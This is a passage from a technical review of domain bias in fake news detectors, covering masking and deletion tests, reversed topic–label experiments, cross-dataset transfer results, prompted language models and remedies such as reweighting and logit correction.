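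*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) illustrates that danger. In two of its three cases, removing random directions hurt the main task more than removing those the original method selected. This didn't happen with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. The paper also restores the deleted information in explicit form to check that performance recovers.

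In fake news detection, the domain and the label are correlated, so the directions that encode one partly encode the other, and deleting the domain may also delete legitimate evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the deletion test assumes a procedure that can remove the target information cleanly. It contrasts this test with activation patching, which copies part of one item's internal state into another's. A researcher could copy the domain directions from a disaster item into a finance item and check whether the score rises.

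### Masking and swapping domain words

Researchers can also change the text and test the detector without interpreting its internal vectors. They give the detector the original item and a copy with its domain words masked or replaced by words from another domain, then compare the scores.

It is difficult to change a report's domain without changing its factual claim. Replacing "flood" with "merger" produces a different claim, which may be more or less plausible. Changing the words around the claim is safer. For example, "a reporter who covers earthquakes writes that the mayor has resigned" and "a reporter who covers share prices writes that the mayor has resigned" make the same claim about the mayor.

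The Weibo21 priors indicate how large the effect could be. Moving an item from finance to disaster raises the prior log-odds by 2.1, which would turn a score of 30% into 78%. The shift should be smaller in a text-only detector if one phrase only partly changes its estimate of the domain.

Names often reveal an article's subject, and *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (2021) offers several ways to mask them. One deletes the names, and another substitutes placeholders such as "person" or "location". A third replaces each person's name with their role at the time, so "Barack Obama" in a 2015 article and "Donald Trump" in a 2020 article both become "President of the United States". This removes the individual but still reveals that the article is about politics, so it is a poor way to hide the domain.

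When masking words changes the score, some of the change may come from the odd look of masked text rather than from the loss of those words. Masking an equal number of unrelated words in the same items shows how much.

Finding no change is also hard to interpret, because other words may carry the same information. After Verma removed the obvious giveaways from ISOT, deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words lowered F1 only from 0.98 to 0.93. Similarly, a detector could still recognise a disaster report without the words "earthquake", "rescue" and "flood".

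Unedited items can supplement the edited ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compares accuracy on two test sets. The first shares the training data's bias, and the second consists of unbiased items that contain at least one of the misleading words. Classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did no better than guessing on the second set. For news, that set could contain equal numbers of real and fake disaster reports.

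### Replacing the domain input

Domain-aware detectors allow a cleaner experiment because the researcher can change the domain label without changing the item. Feng and colleagues did this with EGMD, a detector that uses both text and images. EGMD sends each item to a branch of the network specialised in its domain. They kept the trained model fixed and chose the branch by the item's true domain, by an automatic guess of the domain, or at random.

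| Source of the domain | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|
| True label | 91.63% | 0.54 |
| Inferred from the item | 90.63% | 0.61 |
| Random | 89.27% | 0.72 |

The items are the same in all three rows, so the domain input must affect some verdicts. The effect is modest, with random domains lowering accuracy by 2.4 points. This is partly because EGMD's training rewards the branches for agreeing with one another, so the branch for the wrong domain often still gives the right answer. A detector trained without that reward might lose more accuracy.

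The rise in Total, the summed gaps in error rates, is more informative because it suggests that EGMD uses the domain input mainly to interpret each domain's items correctly. If the input only added the domain's prior, random domain labels would give disaster and finance items the same mixture of priors. Their error rates should then move closer together, but they moved further apart.

The experiment can't detect reliance on the domain through the text and images, which still reveal the subject. It also mixes nine substitutions. A more informative version would run every item with each of the nine domain labels and average the log-odds for each label. If the "disaster" label raised scores by about the same amount for all kinds of items, the detector would be adding a prior. If it raised some scores and lowered others depending on the wording, the label would be changing how the detector uses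 the evidence.

### Reversing the link between topic and label

The tests so far use a finished detector. The reversed-correlation test requires training a new one on data in which topic and label are correlated, then testing it on data in which that correlation is reversed. A detector that has learned the topic instead of the truth should get the test items wrong.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, ran this test on 16 misinformation datasets. They first sampled at most 1,000 items from each dataset, with roughly equal numbers of fake and real items in most of them. An automatic classifier assigned each item to one of eight topics, which they divided into two groups:

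- **Group A:** sports; arts, culture and entertainment; business and finance; health and wellness
- **Group B:** lifestyle and fashion; science and technology; politics; crime

The paper describes training and validation sets that contain real items from group A and fake items from group B. The test set reverses the pairing, with fake items from group A and real items from group B. The control is the same detector trained on an equally large random sample of the dataset, in which topic does not determine the label.

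The table shows accuracy for BERT and DeBERTa, a similar encoder. Wan and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. For the last two datasets, they turned question-answering data into short factual claims.

| Dataset | Test items | DeBERTa, control | DeBERTa, reversed | BERT, control | BERT, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RumourEval | 11 | 81.8% | 63.6% | 72.7% | 36.4% |
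| PHEME | 64 | 79.7% | 64.1% | 79.7% | 25.0% |
| Twitter15 | 23 | 73.9% | 47.8% | 91.3% | 56.5% |
| Twitter16 | 19 | 78.9% | 52.6% | 94.7% | 63.2% |
| Celebrity | 19 | 63.2% | 78.9% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| FakeNews | 22 | 95.5% | 90.9% | 86.4% | 31.8% |
| PolitiFact | 35 | 100.0% | 94.3% | 100.0% | 77.1% |
| GossipCop | 34 | 88.2% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 50.0% |
| Tianchi | 57 | 80.7% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 24.6% |
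| MultiLingual | 61 | 55.7% | 37.7% | 50.8% | 29.5% |
| AntiVax | 16 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| COCO | 44 | 84.1% | 81.8% | 86.4% | 56.8% |
| Kaggle1 | 73 | 100.0% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
| Kaggle2 | 77 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 85.7% |
| NQ-Misinfo | 39 | 82.1% | 69.2% | 79.5% | 48.7% |
| Streaming-Misinfo | 45 | 48.9% | 71.1% | 22.2% | 55.6% |

DeBERTa did worse on twelve datasets, the same on two and better on two. Its average accuracy across the datasets fell from 82% to 73%, while BERT's fell from 79% to 56%. The three other trained detectors also lost accuracy. CMTR, which summarises long texts before classifying them, fell from 81% to 52%. DISC and CATCH come from research on removing misleading associations and try to separate causal features from incidental ones, but their accuracy still fell from 84% to 58% and from 79% to 65%, respectively.

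Many of the individual changes involve only a few items. DeBERTa got 15 of 19 items right instead of 12 on Celebrity, and 7 of 11 instead of 9 on RumourEval. Wan and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the best result, which makes scores on small test sets higher than a typical run would produce. The fall on Tianchi, from 46 correct items out of 57 to 20, is too large to be due to chance.

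#### Which items were in the test sets?

The published figures suggest that the test sets do not match their description. Wan and colleagues report how many fake and real items each topic contains. By those counts, if they had set aside a fifth of both kinds of test item, as in their standard split, the 16 test sets would contain about 1,240 items in total. They contain 639, which is close to a fifth of the fake items from group B alone (656). Individual datasets show the same match, with 64 items in PHEME, where a fifth would be 65, and 57 in Tianchi, where a fifth would be 59. According to the description, those fake items belong in the training set.

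The results of Mistral, a language model that received only a prompt and no training on these datasets, support the same conclusion. It got 1 of the 34 GossipCop items and 3 of the 73 Kaggle1 items right. On ordinary balanced test sets from the same two datasets, it was right 43% and 42% of the time. Mistral can't have learned the pairing of domains with labels in the training data. The most likely explanation for its low scores on the 34 and 73 items is that it calls almost everything true and nearly all of those items are fake.

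If so, each accuracy in the table is the share of fake items that the detector caught, and a detector that leans towards "real" for any reason, such as the balance of labels in training, will score badly. For the test items to have the opposite pairing from the training items, the training fakes would have to come from group A and the real items from group B. By the published counts, Tianchi has 205 such fakes and 377 such real items, while AntiVax has 397 fakes and 35 real items. Label balance alone would therefore lower accuracy on Tianchi, where it collapsed, and raise it on AntiVax, where it was perfect.

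The results still show that changing the training sample can make these detectors perform much worse, but it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the topic. Kaggle1 is a counterexample, because its real items would outnumber its fakes by 417 to 92 in the same pairing, yet DeBERTa still caught 70 of 73 fakes. That dataset evidently contains cues strong enough to outweigh both the topic and the label balance.

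#### What a complete reversal can establish

Even a perfectly built version of the test has limits. When every training item about politics is fake and every one about sport is real, the detector can fit the data by learning either topic or truth. A failure shows that it can learn topic when the two are indistinguishable. The same detector might learn something else from Weibo21, where every domain contains both labels. Wan and colleagues call a complete reversal an extreme situation.

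Unlike the reversed condition, the control both breaks the link between topic and label and provides examples of the combinations that appear in the test. A detector that has never seen a fake sports story may miss one because it is unfamiliar. With equal numbers of fake and real test items, unfamiliarity alone should push accuracy towards 50%. Accuracy well below 50% would mean that the detector had learned a rule that tends to give the wrong label in the test. A test set with only one label doesn't allow that inference.

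### A graded version

*Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) describes a design that avoids several of these problems. It samples the training and test sets so that both have the same overall share of each label and of each group, and gradually varies only the association between group and label.

The normal example from earlier shows what to expect. Suppose there are equal numbers of disaster and finance items, and half of all items are fake. In training, 80% of disaster items and 20% of finance items are fake. The text evidence is as strong as before.

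| Fake share in the test set (disaster / finance) | Accuracy, detector that uses the domain | Accuracy, detector that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20%, as in training | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 50% / 50% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
| 20% / 80%, reversed | 79.8% | 89.4% |

The detector that uses the domain loses 12.5 points between the first row and the last but stays well above 50%, so checking only for results below 50% would miss its reliance on the domain. The slope across the rows is a better sign of that reliance.

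A slope can also come from a lack of data. A detector trained on few real disaster reports makes more mistakes on them, and each row of the table contains more of them than the last. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023), which studied clinical notes from different institutions, found that the benefit of a correction depended on which institution's positive cases became more common in the test. Researchers should therefore run the test twice, reversing the training pairing the second time, and report the errors on real and fake items separately.

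### A worked sequence for one detector

Suppose a text-only detector trained on 60% of Weibo21 flags 210 of 1,000 real disaster reports as fake, but only 60 of 1,000 real finance reports. The disaster reports come from a new collection, since Weibo21 contains only 185 real ones. The training set has about 355 fake disaster items and 111 real ones. The detector could be flagging more disaster reports because it treats anything that looks like disaster news as more likely to be fake, because it reacts to particular words that occur mostly in fakes, or because it was trained on too few real disaster reports.

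The researcher first retrains the detector on altered disaster data, leaving the other domains unchanged, and then masks words in the original detector's input. All the results here are invented.

| Change | Real disaster reports flagged, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 210 |
| Retrain with 111 fake and 111 real disaster items | 130 |
| Retrain with 710 fake and 222 real disaster items | 180 |
| Mask words equally common in real and fake disaster items | 150 |
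| Mask words much more common in fake disaster items | 195 |
| Mask the same number of unrelated words | 205 |

The first retraining removes the domain's prior without adding any real examples. It eliminates 80 false alarms, so a lack of real reports can't be the whole explanation. But it also removes two-thirds of the fake items, including many that contain suspicious words, so it can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the word cues.

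Masking, or hiding selected words from the detector, can test whether it relies on the domain. Hiding words such as "earthquake" and "rescue", which reveal the domain but don't indicate whether a story within it is true, prevents 60 false alarms. Hiding words typical of fake disaster news prevents only 15, and hiding unrelated words prevents 5. The detector therefore seems to use the domain itself much more than particular suspicious words.

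The second retraining doubles the disaster data but keeps the fake share at 76%. This removes 30 false alarms, which were at least partly due to a lack of data. They can't be added to the 80 from the first retraining, because a detector with better text evidence relies less on the prior.

Other results would have led to a different diagnosis. If removing the prior had left the figure at 210 and doubling the data had lowered it to 120, the main problem would have been too little disaster news in the training data. If masking "earthquake" and "rescue" had changed nothing while masking one storm's name had prevented 70 false alarms, the bias would have been tied to that event rather than to the domain.

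## What happens on domains the detector has not seen

Detectors usually make more mistakes on news from a domain missing from their training data. A learned link between domain and label may cause some of these mistakes, but a new domain also differs from the old ones in ways that would cause mistakes even in a detector with no such link.

### What changes in a new domain

A new domain may have a different share of fake items from the known domains. A detector that uses the domain as evidence has no estimate of this share, so it applies the prior of whichever known domains the new items resemble. This is the most direct harm a domain–label shortcut causes. In the earlier worked example, keeping the disaster prior when only 27.4% of items were fake lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

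Unfamiliar vocabulary weakens the text evidence, because the detector was not trained on data showing whether the new words are more common in fake or real items. The prior then has more influence over the verdict. If the text evidence in the example has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2.5, the classifier with the disaster prior gets 55.5% of the items wrong, and the one that ignores the domain gets 30.9% wrong. The shortcut then raises the error rate by about 25 percentage points instead of 6.

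The same cue can also mean different things in different domains. Zhu and colleagues found that publishers of fake health news in Weibo21 express more anger. If true reports about a labour dispute are also angry, a detector that learned the cue from health news will flag them as fake, even if both domains have the same share of fake news. The domain shortcut doesn't cause this mistake, but a domain-aware detector that mistakes the new domain for an old one will interpret cues as it did in the old domain, as well as applying that domain's prior.

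Finally, the people who labelled the new data may have defined "fake" differently. Among the datasets that Dell'Oglio and colleagues compare, satire counts as real in two, and political statements rated "half-true" count as real in another. A detector that has learned to flag satire as fake will misclassify most satirical items in those two datasets. These errors have little to do with a domain–label shortcut.

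### How a detector picks the nearest known domain

Domain-aware detectors generally cannot mark an item as belonging to none of their training domains. M3FEND's nine similarities always add up to 1, so an item unlike anything in the training data still gets a full set of weights. EGMD keeps a running average of the internal vectors for each training domain. If an item has no domain label, EGMD compares it with these averages and uses the branch for the closest one. Feng and colleagues call this closed-set routing and note that it can't create a branch for a new domain.

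Suppose a detector that was not trained on industrial news receives a report that an explosion has closed a chemical plant and the owner's shares have fallen. If it rates the report as 60% disaster and 40% finance and blends the Weibo21 priors in those proportions, it starts from a 57% chance that the report is fake. If it has to choose one domain, it picks disaster and starts from 76%. The prior does less harm when an item resembles all the training domains about equally, because the blended prior is then close to 50%.

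An early alternative was to infer the domains from the data. *Embracing Domain Differences in Fake News*, published in 2021, merged three collections in which 54%, 34% and 8% of the items were fake. Its method links the words in each headline with the users who shared the story, then searches this network for tightly connected communities. Each item belongs partly to several communities, depending on the words and users it shares with them. Unlabelled news from a new domain could therefore form its own community. The paper still reports a substantial drop in performance on domains that were absent or rare in the labelled training data.

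Choosing an expert network by an item's content can also fail on domains the detector has seen. MERMAID, a 2025 detector, has several expert networks and a gate that selects which one to use for each item based on its content. Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained it on 200 items from each of ten datasets and tested it on an equal mixture of all ten. The gate sent most of the test items to the same expert.

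### Training on nine datasets and testing on the tenth

Dell'Oglio and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, covering twelve methods and ten English datasets. They trained and tested each method on the same dataset. They then trained it on one dataset and tested it on each of the others, and finally trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth. The table gives the median F1 score. The last three rows show language models that received only a prompt.

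| Method | Same dataset | One other dataset | Nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifiers (3 methods) | 0.695–0.765 | 0.510–0.520 | 0.520–0.545 |
| Networks without fine-tuned encoders (3 methods) | 0.560–0.605 | 0.500–0.505 | 0.500–0.520 |
| BERT | 0.805 | 0.510 | 0.545 |
| DeBERTa | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| MERMAID | – | – | 0.645 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.740 | 0.745 | 0.730 |
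| Qwen3-32B | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.615 |

The trained detectors lose most of their advantage over guessing, which would score about 0.5. Some of the figures in the last column are doubtful. BERT and logistic regression, one of the word-frequency classifiers, have identical published scores on all ten held-out datasets, which is probably a copying error. Three other methods have nearly identical scores. DeBERTa's results don't have this problem, and the next table breaks them down by dataset. For the middle column of scores, DeBERTa trained on 100 fake and 100 real items from each of the ten datasets.

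| Dataset | Fake share | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on 200 items from each | Trained on the nine others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 50% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Cidii (Islamic issues) | 42% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| FakeVsSatire | 58% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Fakes (war in Syria) | 47% | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Horne (politics) | 38% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Infodemic (COVID-19) | 48% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
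| ISOT | 52% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 44% | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| NDF (Notre-Dame fire) | 39% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| PolitiFact | 36% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

On Cidii, DeBERTa scored 0.44 after training on about 70,000 items from other datasets, but 0.94 after training on 2,000 items that included 200 from Cidii. Those 200 items may have taught it Cidii's vocabulary, the meaning of its cues, its labelling rules or some artefact of how the items were collected. Learning Cidii's proportion of fake items can't explain the gain, because half the items from every dataset were fake.

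The format of the news also affects performance. DeBERTa trained on Celebrity, which consists of articles, averaged 0.68 on other article datasets and 0.55 on those containing social media posts or short claims. To test one difference in how datasets define fake news, Dell’Oglio and colleagues removed both satire datasets from the training data. Some scores changed noticeably, but the general pattern remained.

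### Changing one thing at a time

Switching datasets changes several things at once, and Verhoeven and colleagues try to separate them. Their NELA-based benchmark, misinfo-general, contains 4.2 million articles. They fine-tuned a version of DeBERTa while withholding one kind of article at a time, then tested it on the withheld kind. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

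| What the test articles have in common | MCC, familiar articles | MCC, withheld articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Withheld topics | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Withheld publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Left-biased publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Right-biased publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
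| "Questionable source" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

The COVID-19 result shows that new vocabulary alone need not hurt a detector's performance. The detector was trained on other articles from the same publishers, though none about the pandemic, and the publishers seem to have written about the pandemic much as they wrote about everything else.

Detectors' performance drops by a similar amount on new topics and new publishers. The two sets of withheld articles overlap a little, but Verhoeven and colleagues don't think this explains the similarity. The topic test probably understates the difficulty of a new domain, since each article's label comes from its publisher and a detector can still recognise familiar publishers by their style. The drop on new publishers grew from 0.10 to about 0.5 when the training data was less varied, with only the most prolific publisher for each reliability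 class.

All the splits except the one by year were meant to have similar proportions of reliable and unreliable articles. The F1 scores for the topic and publisher splits are consistent with this, so a change in the overall share of unreliable articles can't explain those losses. But for right-biased publishers, the scores imply that no more than about 15% of the familiar articles were unreliable, compared with about 60% of the withheld ones. The detector labeled roughly 85% of the unreliable right-biased articles as reliable. The scores for "questionable sources" show a similar jump in the unreliable share.

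These estimates are rough because the published scores are averages over six years of data, but they suggest that two of the largest losses occurred where the share of unreliable articles changed most. A detector would make these mistakes if it had learned a low rate of unreliable articles in training, or if its training data had lacked this kind of unreliable publisher.

### Swapping whole datasets

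Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on one dataset at a time and tested it on three. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for fake and real items.

| Training data | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA, 2019 edition | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

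The detector trained on ISOT gave almost every article in Kaggle and FakeNewsNet the same label. If a detector gives every item the same label and gets a share a of them right, its macro-F1 is a / (1 + a). On Kaggle, the ISOT detector's accuracy was 54.8%, for which the formula gives exactly the published 0.354. On FakeNewsNet, its accuracy was 28.5%, for which the formula gives 0.222. The label must have been "fake", since only a quarter of FakeNewsNet is fake. The detector seems to have treated anything that didn't read like Reuters, ISOT's only source of real news, as fake. This shortcut depends on the publisher, so it would have failed even if the subject matter had stayed the same.

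Similar subject matter may help a detector transfer. The detector trained on Kaggle scored 0.816 on ISOT, which is also mostly political, and 0.437 on FakeNewsNet, which is mostly about entertainment. It scored only 0.631 on Kaggle's own test set, and no other detector did much better there. The labels in that test set may be unreliable, so the low scores in the Kaggle column don't necessarily show a failure to transfer.

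### Leaving out one subject

*Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains via LLM-Based Domain-Aware User Modeling* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on politics, entertainment and COVID-19, with and without the target domain in the training data. Only the training data changes within each domain, whereas most studies compare scores on different test sets. Each table cell gives F1 with the domain in training, then without it.

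| Detector | Politics | Entertainment | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-FND | 80.5 → 75.9 | 74.3 → 66.7 | 70.0 → 68.8 |
| M3FEND | 91.7 → 64.8 | 81.5 → 63.8 | 82.8 → 64.1 |
| UPDATE | 91.6 → 53.8 | 81.9 → 61.3 | 84.4 → 58.7 |
| MMHT | 95.1 → 74.1 | 86.9 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 70.6 |
| DAUD | 96.5 → 78.0 | 89.1 → 73.3 | 92.3 → 73.0 |

M3FEND loses between 18 and 27 points. REAL-FND, which makes its features less specific to a domain, loses between 1 and 8 points and overtakes M3FEND in all three domains. Yang and colleagues attribute the largest losses to features that work only in particular domains. That explanation fits M3FEND's design, because a model trained only on entertainment and COVID-19 can describe a political story only in terms of those two domains. But REAL-FND also started with lower scores, so it had less room to fall. Each domain also comes from its own collection, so the labelling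 rules and sources change along with the subject.

DAUD, the team's own method, uses a language model to summarise each story and profile the users who shared it. The detector then looks for patterns that the domains have in common. On unseen domains, DAUD's F1 is 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than the best competing score in the study, but 16 to 19 points lower than when its training data includes the target domain.

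Two other methods from 2026 also use the way news spreads. Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Subgraphs for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection via Causal Disentanglement*, extract parts of the sharing network that should mean the same thing in every domain, and report accuracy gains of 1.2 to 12.2 points over other detectors. *Reasoning through Evolution* (2026) gives a language model selected paths through a sharing network. Data on how news is shared may well transfer better than wording, but a text-only detector can't use it.

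### Even errors on a new dataset

A detector can treat domains more equally on new data because it does worse on all of them. Feng and colleagues trained four text-and-image detectors on an older Weibo dataset and tested them on Weibo21. The table compares their results with those of the same detectors trained on Weibo21 itself.

| Detector | Accuracy, trained on Weibo21 | Total | Accuracy, trained on older Weibo data | Total |
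|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSRU | 70.9% | 0.95 | 64.5% | 1.82 |
| MMDFND | 88.7% | 1.59 | 75.3% | 1.20 |
| DAMMFND | 91.6% | 0.93 | 76.7% | 0.63 |
| EGMD | 91.6% | 0.54 | 79.4% | 0.46 |

DAMMFND makes almost three times as many mistakes after the transfer, but its Total falls by a third. Three of the four detectors would appear to have improved if we looked only at their Totals.

A larger test set may explain part of the fall in Total. At DAMMFND's new error rate, chance alone would produce a Total of about 0.7 on a fifth of Weibo21, which is more than the measured 0.63. The transfer test therefore probably included many more items, which would reduce the part of Total that comes from chance.

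The results by domain give little sign that the share of fake items caused the losses. In entertainment, that share is almost the same in both datasets (31% and 30%), but DAMMFND's accuracy is 20 points lower after training on the older data. In health, the share falls from 74% to 52%, and accuracy is only 10 points lower. The older dataset has no disaster category, yet DAMMFND gets 78.6% of disaster items right, slightly more than its overall 76.7%. A bias towards the "fake" label may have helped, since 76% of disaster items are fake. Still, accuracy was no lower on the unseen domain than on the familiar ones, which suggests that most of the loss came from the change of dataset.

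### Prompted language models

A language model that receives only a prompt is a useful comparison because it hasn't been fitted to the share of fake news in any training collection. Any tendency to label news on a particular subject as fake must come from its general training or the prompt. In the tests by Dell'Oglio and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had a median F1 of 0.77, compared with DeBERTa's 0.60 on held-out datasets and 0.865 on familiar ones.

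Qwen3-32B is used without training, so no dataset is held out for it, and it classifies much the same items in all three columns. Its identical medians are therefore less impressive than they look, and the level of the score is more informative.

Results from other studies vary widely. Kishi and colleagues got macro-F1 scores of 0.667, 0.604 and 0.851 on Kaggle, FakeNewsNet and ISOT with Llama 3.1, but only 0.439, 0.360 and 0.642 with GPT-OSS-20B, which labeled too many articles fake. In the study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 63.8 on politics, 43.1 on entertainment and 61.7 on COVID-19, no better than M3FEND did on domains it had never seen. A prompted model can therefore avoid learning how common fake articles are in each domain of a training set and still be strongly biased toward one label.

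Putting examples in the prompt can bring back some of the cross-domain problem. Dell'Oglio and colleagues found that examples from other datasets often failed to help and sometimes lowered the score. Choosing the six training items most similar to each test item worked better when good matches were available. This raised Zephyr's F1 on an equal mixture of the ten datasets from 0.55 to 0.71.

These scores are hard to interpret mainly because the language models' training data may include the articles, the fact-checks or later reports on what happened. The ten datasets cover news from 2007 to 2021, and the models were trained on text collected later. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for this. They argue that the effect is probably limited, because examples from other datasets sometimes lower the scores. But irrelevant examples could lower a model's score even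 on stories that were in its training data.

On a sample of 28,000 articles balanced across publishers and topics, DeepSeek Reasoner had an MCC of 0.52 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the fine-tuned detector. Verhoeven and colleagues saw signs of outside knowledge in the language models' written reasoning, which often mentioned publishers quoted in an article and how reliable they were. Such knowledge is useful in practice, but it means the publishers weren't new to the models. Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, reached only 0.25 on the full collection.

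All the language models named so far date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. Newer models may reason better, but these old test items are also more likely to be in their training data. *MRAFnd* (2026) combines text and images with retrieved information and classifies 86.3% of Weibo21 items correctly without training on labelled news. DAMMFND scores well below that, at 76.7% after transfer, but the two results come from different test set-ups. A fair test of either approach would use news published after the language model's training ended.

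### How much of the drop comes from the domain–label link

No study measures this directly, but the changes in fake share allow rough estimates. In the nine-to-one experiments by Dell'Oglio and colleagues, the mismatch is largest for PolitiFact, which is 36% fake, while the other nine datasets together are 49% fake. Using the wrong share adds about half a percentage point to the error if the text evidence is as strong as in the earlier normal example, and about 2.4 points with the much weaker text evidence (a standard deviation of 1). DeBERTa's median F1 fell by 0.265, so the wrong overall fake share explains very little of the loss.

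A change in the share of fake articles explains more of the drop in score when the change is large. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on the 2019 edition of NELA and tested it on the 2020 edition, where the fake share is 52% instead of 22%. Macro-F1 fell from 0.787 to 0.613. If the strength of the normal text evidence is set to match the first score, the new share alone lowers macro-F1 to about 0.75, which is about 4 of the 17 points lost. The new publishers and events in the later edition probably caused much of the rest. In Verma's test on new ISOT topics, the changed fake share accounted for about three-quarters of the drop.

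These estimates cover only the overall fake share. A pool of datasets can be half fake and still contain subjects that are almost entirely fake or real, and a detector may apply what it learned about those subjects to similar news in the held-out dataset. The published results don't include the fake share or error rate for each subject, so the link between subject and label could have a larger effect than the estimates suggest.

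A controlled experiment could measure how much of a familiar domain's prior a detector carries over to an unseen one. Researchers could remove disaster news from Weibo21 and find the remaining domain that the detector treats as most similar, perhaps society. They would then train the detector twice on equal numbers of items, once with society mostly fake and once with it mostly real, and adjust the other domains to keep the overall fake share constant. They would test both versions on the same disaster reports. Unlike the reversed-correlation test, this would change the labels only in domains other than the one being tested. If the first version rated both fake and real disaster reports as more likely to be fake, the difference would measure the carryover from society. To rule out a change in how the detector uses particular cues, the researchers could repeat the test with disaster reports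 whose wording gives little evidence either way.

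## What happens when training is changed to weaken the link

Changing how a detector is trained can test what causes domain bias. If researchers weaken the link between domain and label and the detector's error rates across domains become more similar, the link probably contributed to the gap. This inference holds only if nothing else changed, and most published remedies change several things at once.

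### Reweighting the training items

The most direct remedy keeps the training items and changes how much each one counts. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use a weight that for news would be

weight = P(domain) × P(label) / P(domain, label)

Each item's weight is the number of items that its combination of domain and label would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the number it actually has. For a real news item in Weibo21's disaster domain, the weight is (776 × 4,640) / (9,128 × 185) = 2.13.

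| Domain | Weight of a real item | Weight of a fake item |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 2.13 | 0.65 |
| Military | 1.44 | 0.76 |
| Politics | 1.42 | 0.77 |
| Society | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| Health | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Education | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Science | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| Entertainment | 0.73 | 1.61 |
| Finance | 0.70 | 1.79 |

With this reweighting, every domain is 49.2% fake, the same as the whole dataset, so the domain alone no longer helps predict the label. At the start of ordinary training, a network weight that responds to disaster vocabulary gets 591 pushes up and 185 down. After reweighting, the totals are 382 up and 394 down, which almost cancel out.

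In the earlier example with normally distributed text evidence, this would make the error rates equal in all nine domains, so the true Total (the summed gaps in error rates) would fall from 0.74 to 0. However, overall error would rise from 9.9% to 10.6% on a test set with the same share of fake news in each domain as Weibo21.

Reweighting leaves several other problems in place. The society domain still has eleven times the influence of the science domain, because the weights preserve each domain's share of the total. The detector is still trained on only 185 different real disaster reports, however heavily each is weighted. A storm's name that occurs only in fake disaster items still predicts the label within that domain, as does any subtopic whose fake share differs from that of its domain. If reweighting narrowed the gap between disaster and finance, that would therefore be fairly specific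 evidence that the domain's prior contributed to the gap, but if the gap stayed, any of these other problems could be the cause.

Makar and colleagues show that with unlimited data, reweighting alone removes the dependence on the shortcut. With limited data, it makes the results less stable because a few heavily weighted items have a large influence. This effect should be modest on Weibo21, where the 9,128 weighted items are equivalent to about 8,200 unweighted ones by the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights). The reduction is larger within disaster news, where 776 items are equivalent to about 550.

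The method also needs articles for every combination of domain and label. In ISOT, no subject value has both real and fake articles, so there are no articles in the missing combinations to weight more heavily.

### Subtracting the prior from the score

A researcher can also leave training alone and correct the finished detector's scores. For disaster news this means subtracting the prior, 1.16, from the log-odds of every item, and for finance it means adding 0.97. With unlimited data and a detector that uses the priors in full, this gives almost the same verdicts as reweighting. (Reweighting leaves the overall prior of −0.03 in place.)

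A real detector may have learned only part of the prior. Suppose the detector in the normal example adds 0.58 to disaster items, half of what the data would justify. Subtracting the full 1.16 would then bias it by 0.58 in the opposite direction, with a false positive rate of 6.9% and a false negative rate of 15.4%.

*Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by making the correction during training. Applied to news, the method would add the prior to the network's score before computing the loss, then leave it out when the detector is in use. The network doesn't have to learn the prior because the training program supplies it. At the start, each fake disaster item pushes the score up by 0.24 and each real one pushes it down by 0.76. Over 591 fake items and 185 real ones, the pushes in each direction total 141, so they cancel out.

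In the ideal case, the corrected loss provably leads to the classifier with the highest average accuracy over all combinations of label and group. Each combination counts equally in that average, so 185 real disaster reports have the same total weight as 1,471 fake society stories.

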